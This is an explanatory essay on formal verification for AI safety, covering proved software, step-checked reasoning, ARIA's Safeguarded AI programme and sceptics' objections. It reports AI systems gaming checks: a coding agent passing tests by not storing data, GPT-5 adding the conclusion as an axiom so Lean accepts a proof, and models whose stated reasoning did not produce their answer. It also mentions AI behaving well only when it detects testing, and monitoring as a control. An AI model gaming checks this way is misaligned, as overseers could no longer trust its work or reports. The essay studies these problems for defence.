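Programmers often leave working code alone for fear of breaking it. With lean-zip, AI agents can try risky changes to the program because the theorem stays fixed. After each change, the agents repair the proof if necessary and Lean checks it again. If a new version loses data on any file within the size limit, it has no valid proof, so the agents have to discard it.

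Lorica reports a benchmark in which the improved lean-zip compressed 212 megabytes of files in 4.57 seconds, against 5.77 seconds for a Rust implementation. Other highly optimised libraries were still faster, and lean-zip used more memory. He compares this with a case in which a coding agent made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data, and the database still passed its tests.

If speed were the only goal, an agent could cheat in a similar way on lean-zip by making both functions copy their input, and the theorem would still hold. The benchmark therefore has to measure compressed file size as well as running time.

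For a few programs, a theorem can specify the output completely. FizzBuzz is a children's counting game in which players replace multiples of 3 with "Fizz" and multiples of 5 with "Buzz". Programmers have competed to print its sequence as fast as possible. Gopinathan (2026), in *FizzBuzz at the Frontier*, had AI agents write 1,053 lines of assembly code, which gives instructions to the processor almost directly. A single Lean theorem covers every byte that the program prints, on up to 64 threads. Even the program's slowest run, at 334 gigabytes per second, beat the best human-written version on the same machine. Hardly anyone would check such code by reading it, which makes the proof useful. But few useful programs have a specification as simple as the rules of FizzBuzz.

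Agents can also write software and its theorems together. De Moura (2026), in *Lean for AI, AI for Lean*, reports that ten agents produced a small programming language in one weekend, with 52 theorems and five proved optimisations. He did not write or edit any of the code.

### Joining proved parts

De Moura expects proofs to help most when engineers combine many components. Two components that pass all their tests may still fail together, because one may rely on something that the other doesn't provide. De Moura argues that if each component is proved to meet a shared specification, the combination is correct "by construction".

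Suppose one component passes its output to another. If the first is proved to guarantee B whenever its input satisfies A, and the second is proved to guarantee C whenever its input satisfies B, then together they guarantee C whenever the first component's input satisfies A. This follows from the two proved guarantees, so nobody has to look inside either component again.

However, A, B and C cover only what somebody thought to write down. Suppose a website compresses each page and then encrypts it. The compressor provably loses nothing, and the encryption provably hides everything about the page except its length. Compressors save space by storing repeated text only once, so an attacker who can add text to the page can test guesses at a secret elsewhere on it. A correct guess creates a repetition, which makes the compressed page shorter. The attacker can therefore work out the secret from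 the page's length, even though both proofs are valid.

Programs that are safe alone can also fail when they share data or memory. For example, two programs might each check that an account holds enough money before withdrawing any. If both see a balance of £100 and then each withdraws £80, the account ends up £60 overdrawn. Similarly, two components that each stay within 600 megabytes of memory may not fit together on a machine with 1,000.

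De Moura gives the example of an AI that rewrites an encryption library, producing code that takes a slightly different path depending on the bits of the secret key. The code passes every test, but an attacker who measures how long it runs can learn something about the key. He proposes including timing in the specification, by requiring that no branch and no pattern of memory access depend on the key. The faulty code would then have no valid proof. He says that a verification platform needs specialised languages for stating such requirements about timing, memory and hardware.

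The same remedy works for the other examples. A specification can require the check and the withdrawal to happen as a single step, and it can give each component a memory limit so engineers can add the limits up. The website's specification can forbid the length of a message from depending on a secret. But somebody has to think of each addition, and each one makes the proof harder. De Moura's "by construction" is therefore right about the properties in the shared specification, but too strong as a claim that the whole system is sound.

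The two faults in lean-zip are weaker evidence for the objection than they may seem, because both arose where proved code met unproved code, not where two proved components met. Any real system will have many such boundaries until people have verified much more of the software underneath it.

### ARIA's change of plan

One large public programme has moved from gatekeepers to proved software. In 2024 the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a research funder set up by the UK government, launched the £59 million Safeguarded AI programme. The programme's first director was David Dalrymple, who also led the work on *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. According to Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the original aim was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build a consensus for letting powerful AI act only through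 gatekeepers.

Under the plan, some teams would develop the mathematical tools, a non-profit organisation would receive £18 million for the machine learning, and other teams would apply the resulting gatekeeper to areas such as energy networks and clinical trials.

ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that each leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that AI would soon gain many of the abilities the programme needed without its help, and that he would probably select none of the applicants. ARIA's technology chief suggested stopping it immediately. ARIA spent the £18 million on the tools instead.

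ARIA then dropped its plans for a further round of projects in the physical world. The programme had hoped to demonstrate a much less risky way of giving people access to AI than an ordinary chat service, on the assumption that the most dangerous dual-use models might stay out of general circulation. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains the decision by saying that this assumption had turned out to be false. The same problem affects gatekeepers more generally, because a gatekeeper offers much less protection if people can get a similar AI without one.

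Nora Ammann succeeded Dalrymple as director and published a new thesis in May 2026. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Ammann attributes the change to AI advancing faster than expected and timely international agreement on gatekeepers becoming less likely. The new goal is narrower than controlling powerful AI, although well-defended computers might be harder for such an AI to attack.

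The new plan has some precedent. In HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, seL4 and other verified components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. The proofs took too much labour to extend this approach to larger systems, but Ammann expects AI to change that. Dalrymple suggested a verified firewall as an early target. It would protect power grids, water systems and air traffic control, where connections that once had their own wires now run over the internet.

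The tools are also supposed to help join proved parts. Ammann wants a common mathematical language for systems that mix software, physical processes and chance, with operators for combining models and a library of results about when they compose. The thesis also lists the reliability and alignment of AI agents as a question even for the modest approach, because agents can do more of the work if they are reliable and well aligned. As they take over the proofs, people's trust depends increasingly on the specifications and assumptions. Ammann therefore plans to keep monitoring whether alignment methods still work as models improve.

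By May 2026 ARIA had committed all the money for tools. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists active theoretical work at Oxford on certifying AI agents and at Birmingham on certificates for systems that involve chance. Several other theory projects have closed. A call for cybersecurity projects, open until 1 July 2026, sought some teams to build and verify security-critical components and others to attack them. In early December ARIA still planned to announce the winners "in the coming months".

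The later version of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* also invites new proposals on a rolling basis. Funded teams will work in eight-week cycles, and a central group of testers will attack each system the teams verify. ARIA expects to support only a few projects this way and may make no awards in some rounds. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027, so teams that start in early 2027 will have less than a year to produce results.

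## The case for reasoning that can be checked step by step

Gatekeepers and software proved correct both depend on someone writing down in advance what a correct result looks like. For many questions, such as whether a tax rule covers an unusual payment, nobody can do that. But an AI can give an argument for its answer, and in every subject, each step of a valid argument must follow from the premises and the steps before it. Some researchers therefore want machines to check the reasoning as well as the result.

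### Right answers from wrong arguments

A model can give the right answer for bad reasons. In *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries*, Chen, Zhou and Zhang (2026) trained a small language model on logic problems and rewarded it mainly for correct final answers. Its accuracy on hard problems rose from 46% to 91%. But an AI judge found a correct answer with valid reasoning on only 22% of the problems, so about three in four correct answers rested on a faulty argument. Faulty arguments could reach correct answers partly because every answer was either "true" or "false", so a guess would be right half the time.

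Rewarding only the final answer gives credit to bad steps that lead to a lucky guess, and none to good steps in an attempt that goes wrong at the end. *VeriLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore rewards parts of an attempt separately. For each question, its models argue for "true", for "false" and for "unknown", and Lean checks the proofs offered for "true" and "false". The argument for "unknown" has no proof to check, because its conclusion is that the premises are insufficient. On six benchmarks, the method improved on the best earlier methods by an average of 1.8% to 6.4%, depending on the model.

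### Checking one step at a time

Systems that check written reasoning, such as VeriCoT, usually wait until the model has finished. By then a mistake may have spread into later steps, or a user may have acted on it. *LogicTrack* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) checks each step before the model goes on to the next.

The model has to write every step in three parts: the premises and earlier conclusions it uses, any background knowledge it relies on (for example, that a father is a parent), and one new conclusion. A language model translates these parts into logic. The step is valid if an SMT solver finds that the translated conclusion cannot be false when the other translated statements are all true.

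For example, suppose a hospital has these rules:

- Every nurse has had the vaccine.
- Everyone who has had the vaccine may enter the ward.
- Everyone who holds a key may enter the ward.
- Nobody who may enter the ward needs an escort.

Ana is a nurse. Asked whether Ana needs an escort, a model answers "no" and gives this argument:

1. Ana is a nurse, so Ana has had the vaccine.
2. Ana has had the vaccine, so Ana holds a key.
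3. Ana holds a key, so Ana may enter the ward and needs no escort.

For step 1, the solver receives the rule about nurses, the fact that Ana is a nurse, and the claim that Ana has not had the vaccine. These cannot all be true, so the step is valid and its conclusion becomes an established fact. For step 2, the solver receives the fact that Ana has had the vaccine, the two rules about entering the ward, and the claim that Ana holds no key. These can all be true, since a vaccinated nurse may enter without a key. Step 2 is therefore invalid, and the model must rewrite it before starting step 3.

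A valid replacement is "Ana has had the vaccine, so Ana may enter the ward", and it follows that Ana needs no escort. The answer is the same as before, so checking only the answer would have missed the fault. Checking only the last step would also have missed it, because step 3 does follow from step 2.

The test has a loophole. If the premises contradict each other, Φ can't hold at all, so Φ and ¬q can't both hold whatever q says, and every step passes. A sound check therefore needs two results from the solver:

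- Φ can hold;
- Φ ∧ ¬q cannot hold.

LogicTrack checks that Φ can hold, and it has a language model judge whether the translated premises really come from the problem and whether the background knowledge is acceptable. Otherwise the model could assume the very claim it was supposed to prove. Each step then gets a score:

score = λ × fidelity + (1 − λ) × validity

Fidelity is 1 if Φ passes all these checks and 0 otherwise. Validity is 1 if the conclusion follows and 0 if the premises refute it or the translation is still malformed after several attempts. A step that the solver can neither prove nor refute gets partial credit, because it may just be too hard to decide. The weight λ is between 0 and 1. To pass, a step must score at least 0.8, and the average over all steps so far must be at least 0.5.

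LogicTrack is less strict in practice than this suggests. If the model fails twice to write an acceptable step, LogicTrack accepts the best-scoring attempt so that the argument can continue. A finished argument may therefore contain steps that failed the check. The same model, GPT-4o-mini, does both the translating and the judging and is told to object only to direct and unambiguous conflicts, so it could easily approve its own mistakes.

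Hu and colleagues tested the method on eight benchmarks with seven small language models. GPT-4o-mini improved the most. It gave a correct answer with every step verified on 47% of problems, up from 22%, and its overall accuracy rose from 71% to 78%. An unverified step isn't necessarily wrong, since the translation may be wrong instead. Some results got worse. On LogiQA, a test of logical reading comprehension, GPT-4o-mini's share of unverified steps fell from 46% to 16%, but its accuracy also fell, from 62% to 55%. On a set of tax law questions, its accuracy rose from 60% to 73%, but a small Gemini model had more unverified steps than before.

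Hu and colleagues also trained models on the rejected steps and their corrections, so that the models would learn to notice and repair their own errors without a solver. One Llama model trained this way answered 68% of questions correctly, compared with 57% when it used the solver. But it scored lower, 39% against 47%, on a measure that weights each correct answer by the share of its steps that the solver can verify, so teaching a model to check itself does not replace an outside check.

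### Training models to write checkable steps

LogicTrack translates whatever reasoning a model produces. A model could instead learn to write reasoning that a checker can read directly. The obvious way is to have it write a Lean proof alongside its argument. Chen, Zhou and Zhang tried this with the same 7-billion-parameter model. It got a correct answer with a verified proof on only 14% of hard problems and 4% of an extra, even harder set. When a proof compiled, it was usually a single command to simplify the statement automatically, and it had little to do with the written argument.

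Their alternative, PRoSFI, requires less of the model. For each step, the model gives a label, the earlier statements the step uses (fewer than five), the rule of logic it applies, and the conclusion in formal notation. The model doesn't have to prove that the conclusion follows, because an automatic prover does that. During training, the model receives a reward of 1 if the answer is correct and every step passes, 0.3 if the answer is correct but some step fails, and 0.1 if the answer is wrong but in the right format. The table gives the percentage of problems each version of the model answered correctly, and the percentage it answered correctly with reasoning that the AI judge rated valid.

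| What training rewarded | Hard set: correct | Hard set: correct and valid | Extra set: correct | Extra set: correct and valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | 91.3 | 22.0 | 87.0 | 11.9 |
| Answers with full Lean proofs | 92.3 | 33.1 | 83.2 | 10.5 |
| Answers with structured steps (PRoSFI) | 93.0 | 76.1 | 91.9 | 56.1 |

Chen and colleagues found a similar effect on puzzles about people who either always lie or always tell the truth. They trained on puzzles with three to seven people. On puzzles with eight, PRoSFI raised the share of correct answers with valid reasoning from 48% to 81%, and accuracy rose slightly too.

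These are large improvements, but the problems were unusually convenient because their premises were already written in logic, so the model never had to translate them from English. Even a fully verified list of steps may leave out part of the written argument, so Chen and colleagues relied on an AI judge to assess the whole argument.

*Sequent-Prover* (Ganguly, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains models to solve problems stated in ordinary language by writing small programs for an SMT solver, reading the results and repairing mistakes before answering. To get training examples, Ganguly and colleagues ran another model many times on each problem. They kept the attempts that ended in the correct answer and included at least one nontrivial solver run that used the facts of the problem. This works even if the other model is unreliable, because a model that succeeds on one attempt in ten will succeed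 at least once in 16 attempts about 81% of the time. In a further round of training, the models learned to prefer these attempts to ones with a wrong answer or weak support.

Across 37 benchmarks, the smallest model's accuracy rose from 85.6% to 97.0%, and the share of problems it answered correctly on all four attempts rose from 64.1% to 91.7%. The largest model had little room to improve, and its accuracy rose from 99.1% to 99.5%. To see where the gains came from, Ganguly and colleagues trained a version of the small model on final answers alone. On five hard benchmarks, this version answered 13% of problems correctly on all four attempts, compared with 41% for a model trained on the full attempts, at the same stage of training. The models had evidently learned something from the solver work.

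A correct answer from Sequent-Prover doesn't always come with a proof. The training examples needed only one meaningful result from the solver, which could be a test of whether the premises are consistent. In the small model's correct attempts, 36% of solver runs ended in a contradiction, which a proof like the one about Ana requires, up from 13% before training.

### Bending the translation

A solver checks formulas, so a person or program must first translate English sentences into them. Ganguly and colleagues acknowledge that no automatic check can certify that a translation preserves the meaning. Most problems have no reference translation to compare against, and no algorithm can always decide whether two formulas are equivalent.

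A model that translates a problem into Lean before proving it can cheat. If it can't prove the conclusion from the premises, it can mistranslate a premise or add the conclusion as an axiom. Lean will accept the proof because the conclusion follows from the axioms it was given. Similarly, the formal statement of a mathematical theorem may not match the theorem. Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, tested whether models cheat in this way. They gave GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 303 logic problems in English. The models had to translate each problem into Lean and then prove the conclusion, prove its negation, or report that they could do neither.

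In some runs, Kim and colleagues told the models which answer to prove, whether or not it was right. In others, they added a hint that a literal translation might not be enough. The models usually reported failure instead of forcing a proof. They still produced 124 proofs of wrong answers when they translated and proved in one go, but an AI judge considered the translation faithful in 95 of these cases. The judge found unfaithful translations behind 35% of the wrong answers when the models received the hint and 16% when they did not.

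Kim and colleagues then split the task in two. The model first translated the problem, and then had to prove the conclusion without changing the translation. GPT-5 still cheated in 107 of 909 runs by adding new axioms, more than half of which stated the conclusion itself. It tended to do this after its first attempts at a proof failed. DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed the translation, but its initial translation was sometimes wrong.

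One problem shows both faults. One premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion is that it won the most medals in the last summer Olympic Games. Proving the conclusion requires a rule that connects winning at a place with winning at the games held there. GPT-5 translated both sentences correctly, found no proof and added the conclusion as an axiom, but then answered "uncertain". DeepSeek-R1 translated both sentences into the same formula, which made the proof trivial, and answered "true".

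A program can catch what GPT-5 did by comparing the axioms before and after, much as Comparator does for the benchmark of Erdős problems. This comparison would not catch DeepSeek-R1's error, because nothing changed between the two stages. The AI judge also missed the error, but a person who read the two formulas next to the two sentences could have caught it. Kim and colleagues' finding of no systematic cheating is only moderately reassuring, because they tested only two models and their judge may have missed some unfaithful translations.

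### Models that prove each answer

Another approach is to train models to prove each answer to a simple program, called a verifier, that questions the model about it. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) propose this in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*. They give the example of a student, Bob, who asks a language model an algebra question and gets the answer 42. The model scores 90% on algebra tests, but Bob can't tell from this average whether 42 is right.

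Sometimes a single message is enough. Amit and colleagues trained a small model to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers and to prove its answer. Suppose it claims that the greatest common divisor of 210 and 154 is 14. It can prove this by sending the numbers 3 and −4. The verifier checks that 14 divides both 210 and 154, and that

3 × 210 − 4 × 154 = 14.

Any number that divides both 210 and 154 also divides the left side of this equation, so it divides 14 and can't be larger than 14. If the model had output 7 instead, no two integers would have worked, because every sum of multiples of 210 and 154 is a multiple of 14.

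Other claims need an interactive proof, in which the verifier asks unpredictable questions. Suppose someone claims to taste the difference between two brands of tea. You pour one at random, out of sight, and ask which it is. A person who can't tell them apart has a one-in-two chance of being right each time, and about a one-in-a-million chance of being right 20 times in a row. So 20 correct answers can convince you that the person can taste the difference, even if you don't learn how they do it.

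Let F(x) be the correct answer to question x. A verifier has soundness error s if:

for every question x, every wrong answer y ≠ F(x) and every prover P, the probability that P gets the verifier to accept y is at most s.

"Every prover" includes a hostile one with unlimited computing power and a copy of the verifier's program. The guarantee holds for Bob's particular question, however unusual. But the model's ability to convince the verifier holds only on average. If the model convinces the verifier with probability at least β on questions of a certain kind, its answers to them are correct with probability at least β − s. A poor model will often fail to prove its answers, which wastes Bob's time, but it is unlikely to mislead him.

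The soundness error can be very small. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework* (2026), which uses such protocols to test AI agents, includes six families of tasks with a soundness error below 2⁻²³, or about one in eight million. Checking can also require little computation. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) applies interactive proofs to AI safety and describes protocols in which the verifier's work grows almost in proportion to the length of the input.

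In theory, interactive proofs can cover every yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. But somebody has to design a verifier for each kind of task, and F(x) needs a mathematical definition, which exists for Bob's algebra question but may not for the lawyer's tax question. Self-proving models therefore give a much stronger guarantee than LogicTrack, but only for questions where people could already specify the right answer.

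Researchers have tried to extend the idea by using a language model, which can discuss any subject, as the verifier. This loses the guarantee, because the model may accept a bad argument or reject a good one. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), such a verifier's verdicts were close to chance on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions on which it lacked the necessary knowledge. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) uses a person as the verifier and accounts for that person's mistakes in its bounds.

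### What people gain from following an argument

A proof can pass a machine check without helping anyone understand the result. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical articles written by its models, many of them with Lean proofs. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman believes results that Lean has verified, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". Without having studied OpenAI's results, Friedman does not claim to know that they are true.

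Friedman, drawing on the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes, describes a proof as a dialogue between someone who makes a claim and a sceptic who accepts it only when forced to. Lean automates the sceptic's role. People who do the sceptic's work themselves also develop an intuition for the subject. For example, anyone who tries to picture a straight line crossing a circle three times soon sees why it can't. Friedman recalls explaining a research problem to a famous mathematician, who worked out in one conversation which assumptions it would need, something that had taken Friedman and an adviser months.

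This kind of understanding matters for safety because a solver does not check its premises. Someone who follows the argument about Ana may notice that the hospital's rules say nothing about nurses with an infectious disease. The solver won't flag this omission, because every step is valid. *Asking the Right Question* (2026), an essay from Stanford, therefore suggests that people check the short, readable part of an argument while a formal system checks the long, mechanical part. This seems sensible, provided the readable part contains all the assumptions that need human judgement.

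Making a model show readable, checkable reasoning could also make it less accurate. Amit and colleagues mention related research in which a model learns to write for people by trying to convince a second model, but the evidence on accuracy loss here comes from the experiments with solvers. PRoSFI's structured steps did not reduce accuracy. Full Lean proofs lowered the same model's accuracy by about four percentage points on the extra problems, and LogicTrack lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on LogiQA by seven points. The loss seems to depend on whether the model can manage the required format. However, solvers and AI judges did the scoring in these experiments, and a step that a solver can check may still be hard for a person to follow.

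### Reasoning that did not lead to the answer

The main objection to checking written reasoning is that the reasoning may not have produced the answer. Kim and colleagues report, for example, that DeepSeek-R1 translated "a design by Max" in one of their problems as a design that Max adores. In its written reasoning, the model noted this reading and concluded that the answer was uncertain, but it then answered "true", when the correct answer was "false".

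Bao, Fu and Witbrock (2025), in *Conflict-Aware Fusion*, found something similar in GPT-4o, an older model. They gave it contradictory premises, such as "A implies B", "A" and "not B", and counted an answer as correct only if the model stopped at the contradiction. GPT-4o did so on 56% of questions. In other cases it often pointed out the contradiction and then concluded B anyway. The model's written check had no effect on what it wrote next, but a solver that tested only this step would have passed it, because B does follow from these premises in ordinary logic.

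The best reply is that the origin of an answer doesn't matter if the argument for it is sound. A lecture on Lean from MIT (2026) makes this point about machine-checked proofs. Mathematicians often guess a theorem before finding the proof, and this doesn't count against the proof. If the premises in Ana's case are true and each step follows, she needs no escort, even if the model guessed that answer first.

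This reply works only if the system takes its answer from the checked argument and not from whatever the model writes at the end. It also assumes a correct translation, so it doesn't help with Max's design.

The reply does not help someone who reads an AI's reasoning to find out what the AI is trying to do. The travel agency's AI, for example, could recommend the hotel that pays the agency a commission. It could argue that the room is available, within budget and close to the station, without mentioning the commission or a better hotel next door. Every premise would be true and every step valid, so a checker could reject the recommendation only if somebody had required the argument to compare all the hotels.

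## The case against relying on formal verification

Supporters of gatekeepers, formally verified software and checkable reasoning all expect proofs to cover something that matters for safety. Most sceptics like formal verification, and some build tools for it, but they doubt it can give guarantees about the AI dangers people fear most. They would rather researchers spent more time on other methods.

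### The missing examples

In 2024 Andrew Dickson argued that formal safety proofs for physical systems are nowhere near practical. Tegmark and Omohundro had proposed DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and drones that act only after a formal check. Dickson reasoned that such proofs would be worth a great deal of money even without any new danger from AI, so if they were nearly practical, it would be easy to name several examples. He knew of none for any engineered system in the physical world. Even self-driving cars, which have attracted heavy investment and put lives at risk, come without a proof that they won't crash.

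The closest example Dickson found was the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a verification tool to show that the landing software would not fail because of its own bugs, but nobody proved that the rover would land. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and he cites an analysis that attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from 50% to 40%.

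The argument assumes that people build valuable things once they become practical. They don't always, because, as Kleppmann pointed out, developers often don't bear the cost of their products' failures. There may also have been no examples in 2024 because proofs were expensive, and AI has since made them cheaper. But Dickson's main objections concern describing the physical world and getting the data to do so, and cheaper proofs don't help much if nobody can describe a drone's motors, the wind and the people below it.

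Dickson accepted that AI would probably help with proving theorems, but he expected much less help with modelling and specification. Human experts have spent millions of hours modelling physics and biology, and their models are still far from what a safety proof would need. An AI at the level of a human expert would only add more of the same labour, so he thought decisive help would have to come from a superintelligence, and by then it would be too late.

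This underestimates what extra labour could do. Ten thousand AI systems working around the clock at human speed would do a million hours of work in about four days. However, much of the work depends on experiments, which take time no matter how many experts are available.

Dickson also asked how anyone would know that a proof describes the machine in front of them. Anyone can recheck a mathematical proof, but the buyer of a "provably safe" DNA synthesiser would also have to rule out hidden backdoors and manufacturing defects. Someone using a chatbot over the internet can't inspect the machine. He concluded that such proofs would need continuous physical inspections, which AI companies are unlikely to allow and which could create new security risks.

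Ammann, who now directs ARIA's programme, replied in early 2025 that cryptography can tie a proof to a particular system, provided people can trust the hardware. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) describes having to state such conditions openly as an advantage. Stating them makes them easier to inspect, but people still have to check whether they hold.

### Moving the problem

Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a testing tool that about a million developers use. In *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024), he examines three reasons people give for relying on formal verification and finds none sufficient. The first is that people could prove properties of a model's weights, which he considers hopeless for models of any useful size. Ammann and Omohundro largely agree, so they put the proof outside the network.

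In the design that Dalrymple and colleagues call Guaranteed Safe AI, a verifier proves that an AI is safe according to a world model and a specification. Hatfield-Dodds thinks this takes the problem of showing that an AI is safe and has only "moved it around a bit", because someone must now show that the world model matches the world. He would prefer to ask directly what could go wrong and why.

On DNA synthesis, Hatfield-Dodds took Tegmark and Omohundro to be asking for a proof that each sequence is safe for humans, and said this would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro replied that they only wanted a proof that the synthesis machine would make nothing outside a list approved by a biosafety board. This is far easier to prove, but it leaves the board to answer the hard question of which sequences are safe. Giving that question to the board still helps, since the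 board can take its time and no AI can get the machine to make an unapproved sequence.

The third reason is that AI could write verified tools. Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports this, but not as a substitute for work on AI safety. He doubts that ordinary programs can match machine learning at what it does best, so people will keep using neural networks for those tasks. And an AI that only answers questions is easy to turn into an agent. Somebody can ask it for the best next action, written as robot commands, run the commands, and ask again. Omohundro agrees that this is easy and concludes that society needs infrastructure that no agent can subvert.

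Hatfield-Dodds later added that advocates argue inconsistently. They choose closed, well-understood domains that leave out natural language to show that guarantees are feasible, but point to the dangers of general AI to show that guarantees are important. He noted that different people often make these two arguments. Ammann's defence contains elements of both. It recommends the approach for electrical grids and supply chains and considers it unpromising for chatbots, yet the dangers it lists include AI that can exploit human psychology. Under Ammann's plan, people would never talk to such an AI directly and would receive only checked solutions. This would protect grid operators, but not people who talk to a similar AI elsewhere.

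He also objected that advocates plan to monitor their systems after deployment, which would be pointless if they really had a guarantee. This overlooks that the guarantee Dalrymple and colleagues describe holds only while events fit the world model, and that monitoring is meant to detect events that don't. Still, such a guarantee is weaker than the name "guaranteed safe" suggests. Hatfield-Dodds called the proposal "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration.

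### A bet about a lock

In 2024 Ben Goldhaber and Omohundro published a list of useful projects, also under the title *Provably Safe AI*. One was to design a mechanical lock that provably cannot be picked. Locks are small, engineers understand their mechanics well, and people do attack them. Hatfield-Dodds called the project "a beautifully compact crux for the overall approach" and offered to bet that nobody would attempt it or that the attempt would fail. Omohundro declined, saying he thought such projects should happen, not that they would. Someone who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* accepted and put up $1,000 against $10,000.

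They agreed on these terms:

- Hatfield-Dodds wins at the end of 2026 unless someone has produced a design with a proof that nobody can pick it mechanically, and has made at least three matching locks.
- If the locks exist, experts have until the end of 2027 to try to pick one. Hatfield-Dodds wins if anyone succeeds, and the co-author wins if credible attempts fail.
- If nobody makes a credible attempt, or it is unclear whether anyone made the locks, each side gives half its stake to charity.

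The design must allow at least a thousand different keys, and the attackers get to study it in advance.

Other readers of the list pointed out that defining "pick" would be a large part of the work. It is unclear, for example, whether a key-shaped device with adjustable teeth and pressure sensors would count. Omohundro answered that any security proof is relative to a stated class of attackers. He also suggested how a better lock might work. In ordinary locks, the part that senses the key's shape also checks it, which lockpickers exploit. He would separate these functions so that nothing within an attacker's reach reveals the correct shape.

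At these odds, the co-author needs about a 9% chance of winning to break even on average. The co-author later put the chance below 10% because no relevant project had started in the previous six months, but did not concede. The first deadline is 31 December 2026.

### Proofs that nobody reads

*Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) raised an older objection, arguing that mathematicians come to trust a theorem through a social process. They explain it to colleagues, referees read it, and others restate, generalise and use it in their own work. A proof alone is less conclusive than people think. Alfred Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem was accepted for eleven years before someone found the flaw. In another case, an American and a Japanese group published proofs of contradictory results, and neither could find the other's mistake.

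"Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" (1979) argues that a proof that a program is correct gets none of the attention mathematicians give to each other's proofs, because it is long, shallow and dull. "Nobody is ever going to read it," the paper says, so people must either believe it blindly or not at all. The paper also argues that proofs could not keep up with real software. The payroll of the French national railway used more than 3,000 pay rates, and the specifications of such systems can change daily. The paper sees no reason to think that a changed program would be any easier to verify than the original.

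They also worried that someone must still take an informal step to get from people's informal requirements to a formal program. Their other worry was that engineers who believe a system cannot fail may remove its safeguards, so that it fails badly when it does fail. The designers of Euclid, a programming language meant for verified programs, had made no special provision for handling errors at run time because they expected every program to be verified.

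Omohundro answers that the paper set computer science back by decades and led to today's insecure software. This is hard to establish, because the work that proofs require is enough to explain why engineers avoided them. A *Letter to the Editor* from 1979 makes a better objection. It credits the paper with some excellent observations, but says that the paper offered a choice between ignoring verification and accepting a version that only the most naive supporters of verification believed in.

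Much of the 1979 argument by De Millo and colleagues has since failed. They predicted that nobody would ever verify a system large and flexible enough for real-world work, but seL4, a verified operating system kernel, has run on a helicopter. A proof checker can now check the proof, which leaves people to read the much shorter statement that it proves, as *Asking the Right Question* recommends. In lean-zip, AI agents repair the proof after each change to the program.

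Machine-checked proofs still depend on a social process, in which people examine the checker and the specification. Many people use and examine Lean's kernel, and an outsider, Gopinathan, found the faults that lean-zip's theorems didn't cover. Translating requirements into a specification also remains an informal step. De Millo and colleagues add that a specification is a useful check only if people write it independently of the program. Having the same AI write both is therefore a serious problem.

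### What the sceptics would do instead

Hatfield-Dodds recommends threat modelling, which means listing the harms people worry about and working out why each would or wouldn't happen. He thinks safety depends on the whole system, including the people and institutions around the AI. As an exercise, he asks advocates to write a world model and a specification for a biology laboratory that block dangerous outcomes without blocking the biologist Kevin Esvelt's research.

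For software, he favours the kind of testing that Hypothesis does. A programmer states a property, such as "decompressing a compressed file returns the original", and the tool searches for an input that breaks it. This takes far less work than a proof but covers only the inputs the tool tries. De Millo and colleagues similarly wanted software to be reliable rather than perfect. They suggested building programs from general parts that many people reuse and examine.

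Monitoring has the best record in practice so far. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, which reviewed 38 studies, found it to be the only approach with demonstrated use in production, although it checks only one or a few steps ahead. Monitoring and formal methods overlap, however, since the monitor that prevented most of the violations in He and colleagues' experiments enforced formal rules.

These alternatives have gaps too. Threat modelling depends on beliefs about the world just as a world model does, and tests reveal little about an AI that behaves well only when it recognises that it is being tested. Hatfield-Dodds calls current practice irresponsible and inadequate, and wants to extend it with whatever works, including formal verification.

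### The portfolio reply

Ammann answers that supporters of Guaranteed Safe AI want this too. Verification would be one part of a portfolio, worth serious investment even though it might fail. It would contain a powerful AI while people use its results, without trying to change the AI's goals.

The reply is fair to Ammann's own position, but some advocates have made the claim that sceptics attack. Tegmark and Omohundro call provably safe systems "the only path to controllable AGI" in the subtitle of their paper, and Omohundro maintains that any approach that works against powerful AI must use formal methods.

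Others in the field make more modest claims. An October 2025 post, *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety*, compares computer security, even when it includes proofs, to Swiss cheese, because each layer has holes and safety comes from stacking the layers. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, ranks formal verification of security properties ninth in importance and says verification cannot remove every risk.

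A portfolio of safeguards helps less when its parts fail together. If a proof and a monitor each miss one attack in ten and their failures are independent, only one attack in a hundred gets past both. But if both rely on the same faulty sensor, the monitor may miss the same attacks as the proof.

### How the predictions have turned out

Dickson's forecast that strong guarantees about physical systems would not arrive soon looks right so far. ARIA dropped its plans for further projects in the physical world, and the co-author who bet on the lock has lost confidence. Dickson also thought major help from AI would have to wait for superintelligence, which was wrong for software. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes how one specialist with a fleet of AI agents built and verified a system, from the application down to the chip design, in five weeks. There has been no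 comparable advance in models of the physical world.

Hatfield-Dodds's complaint that there were no demonstrations to examine is out of date for closed domains, since He et al. have tested agents that must prove their plans safe. The complaint still holds for the open-ended settings that worry people most.

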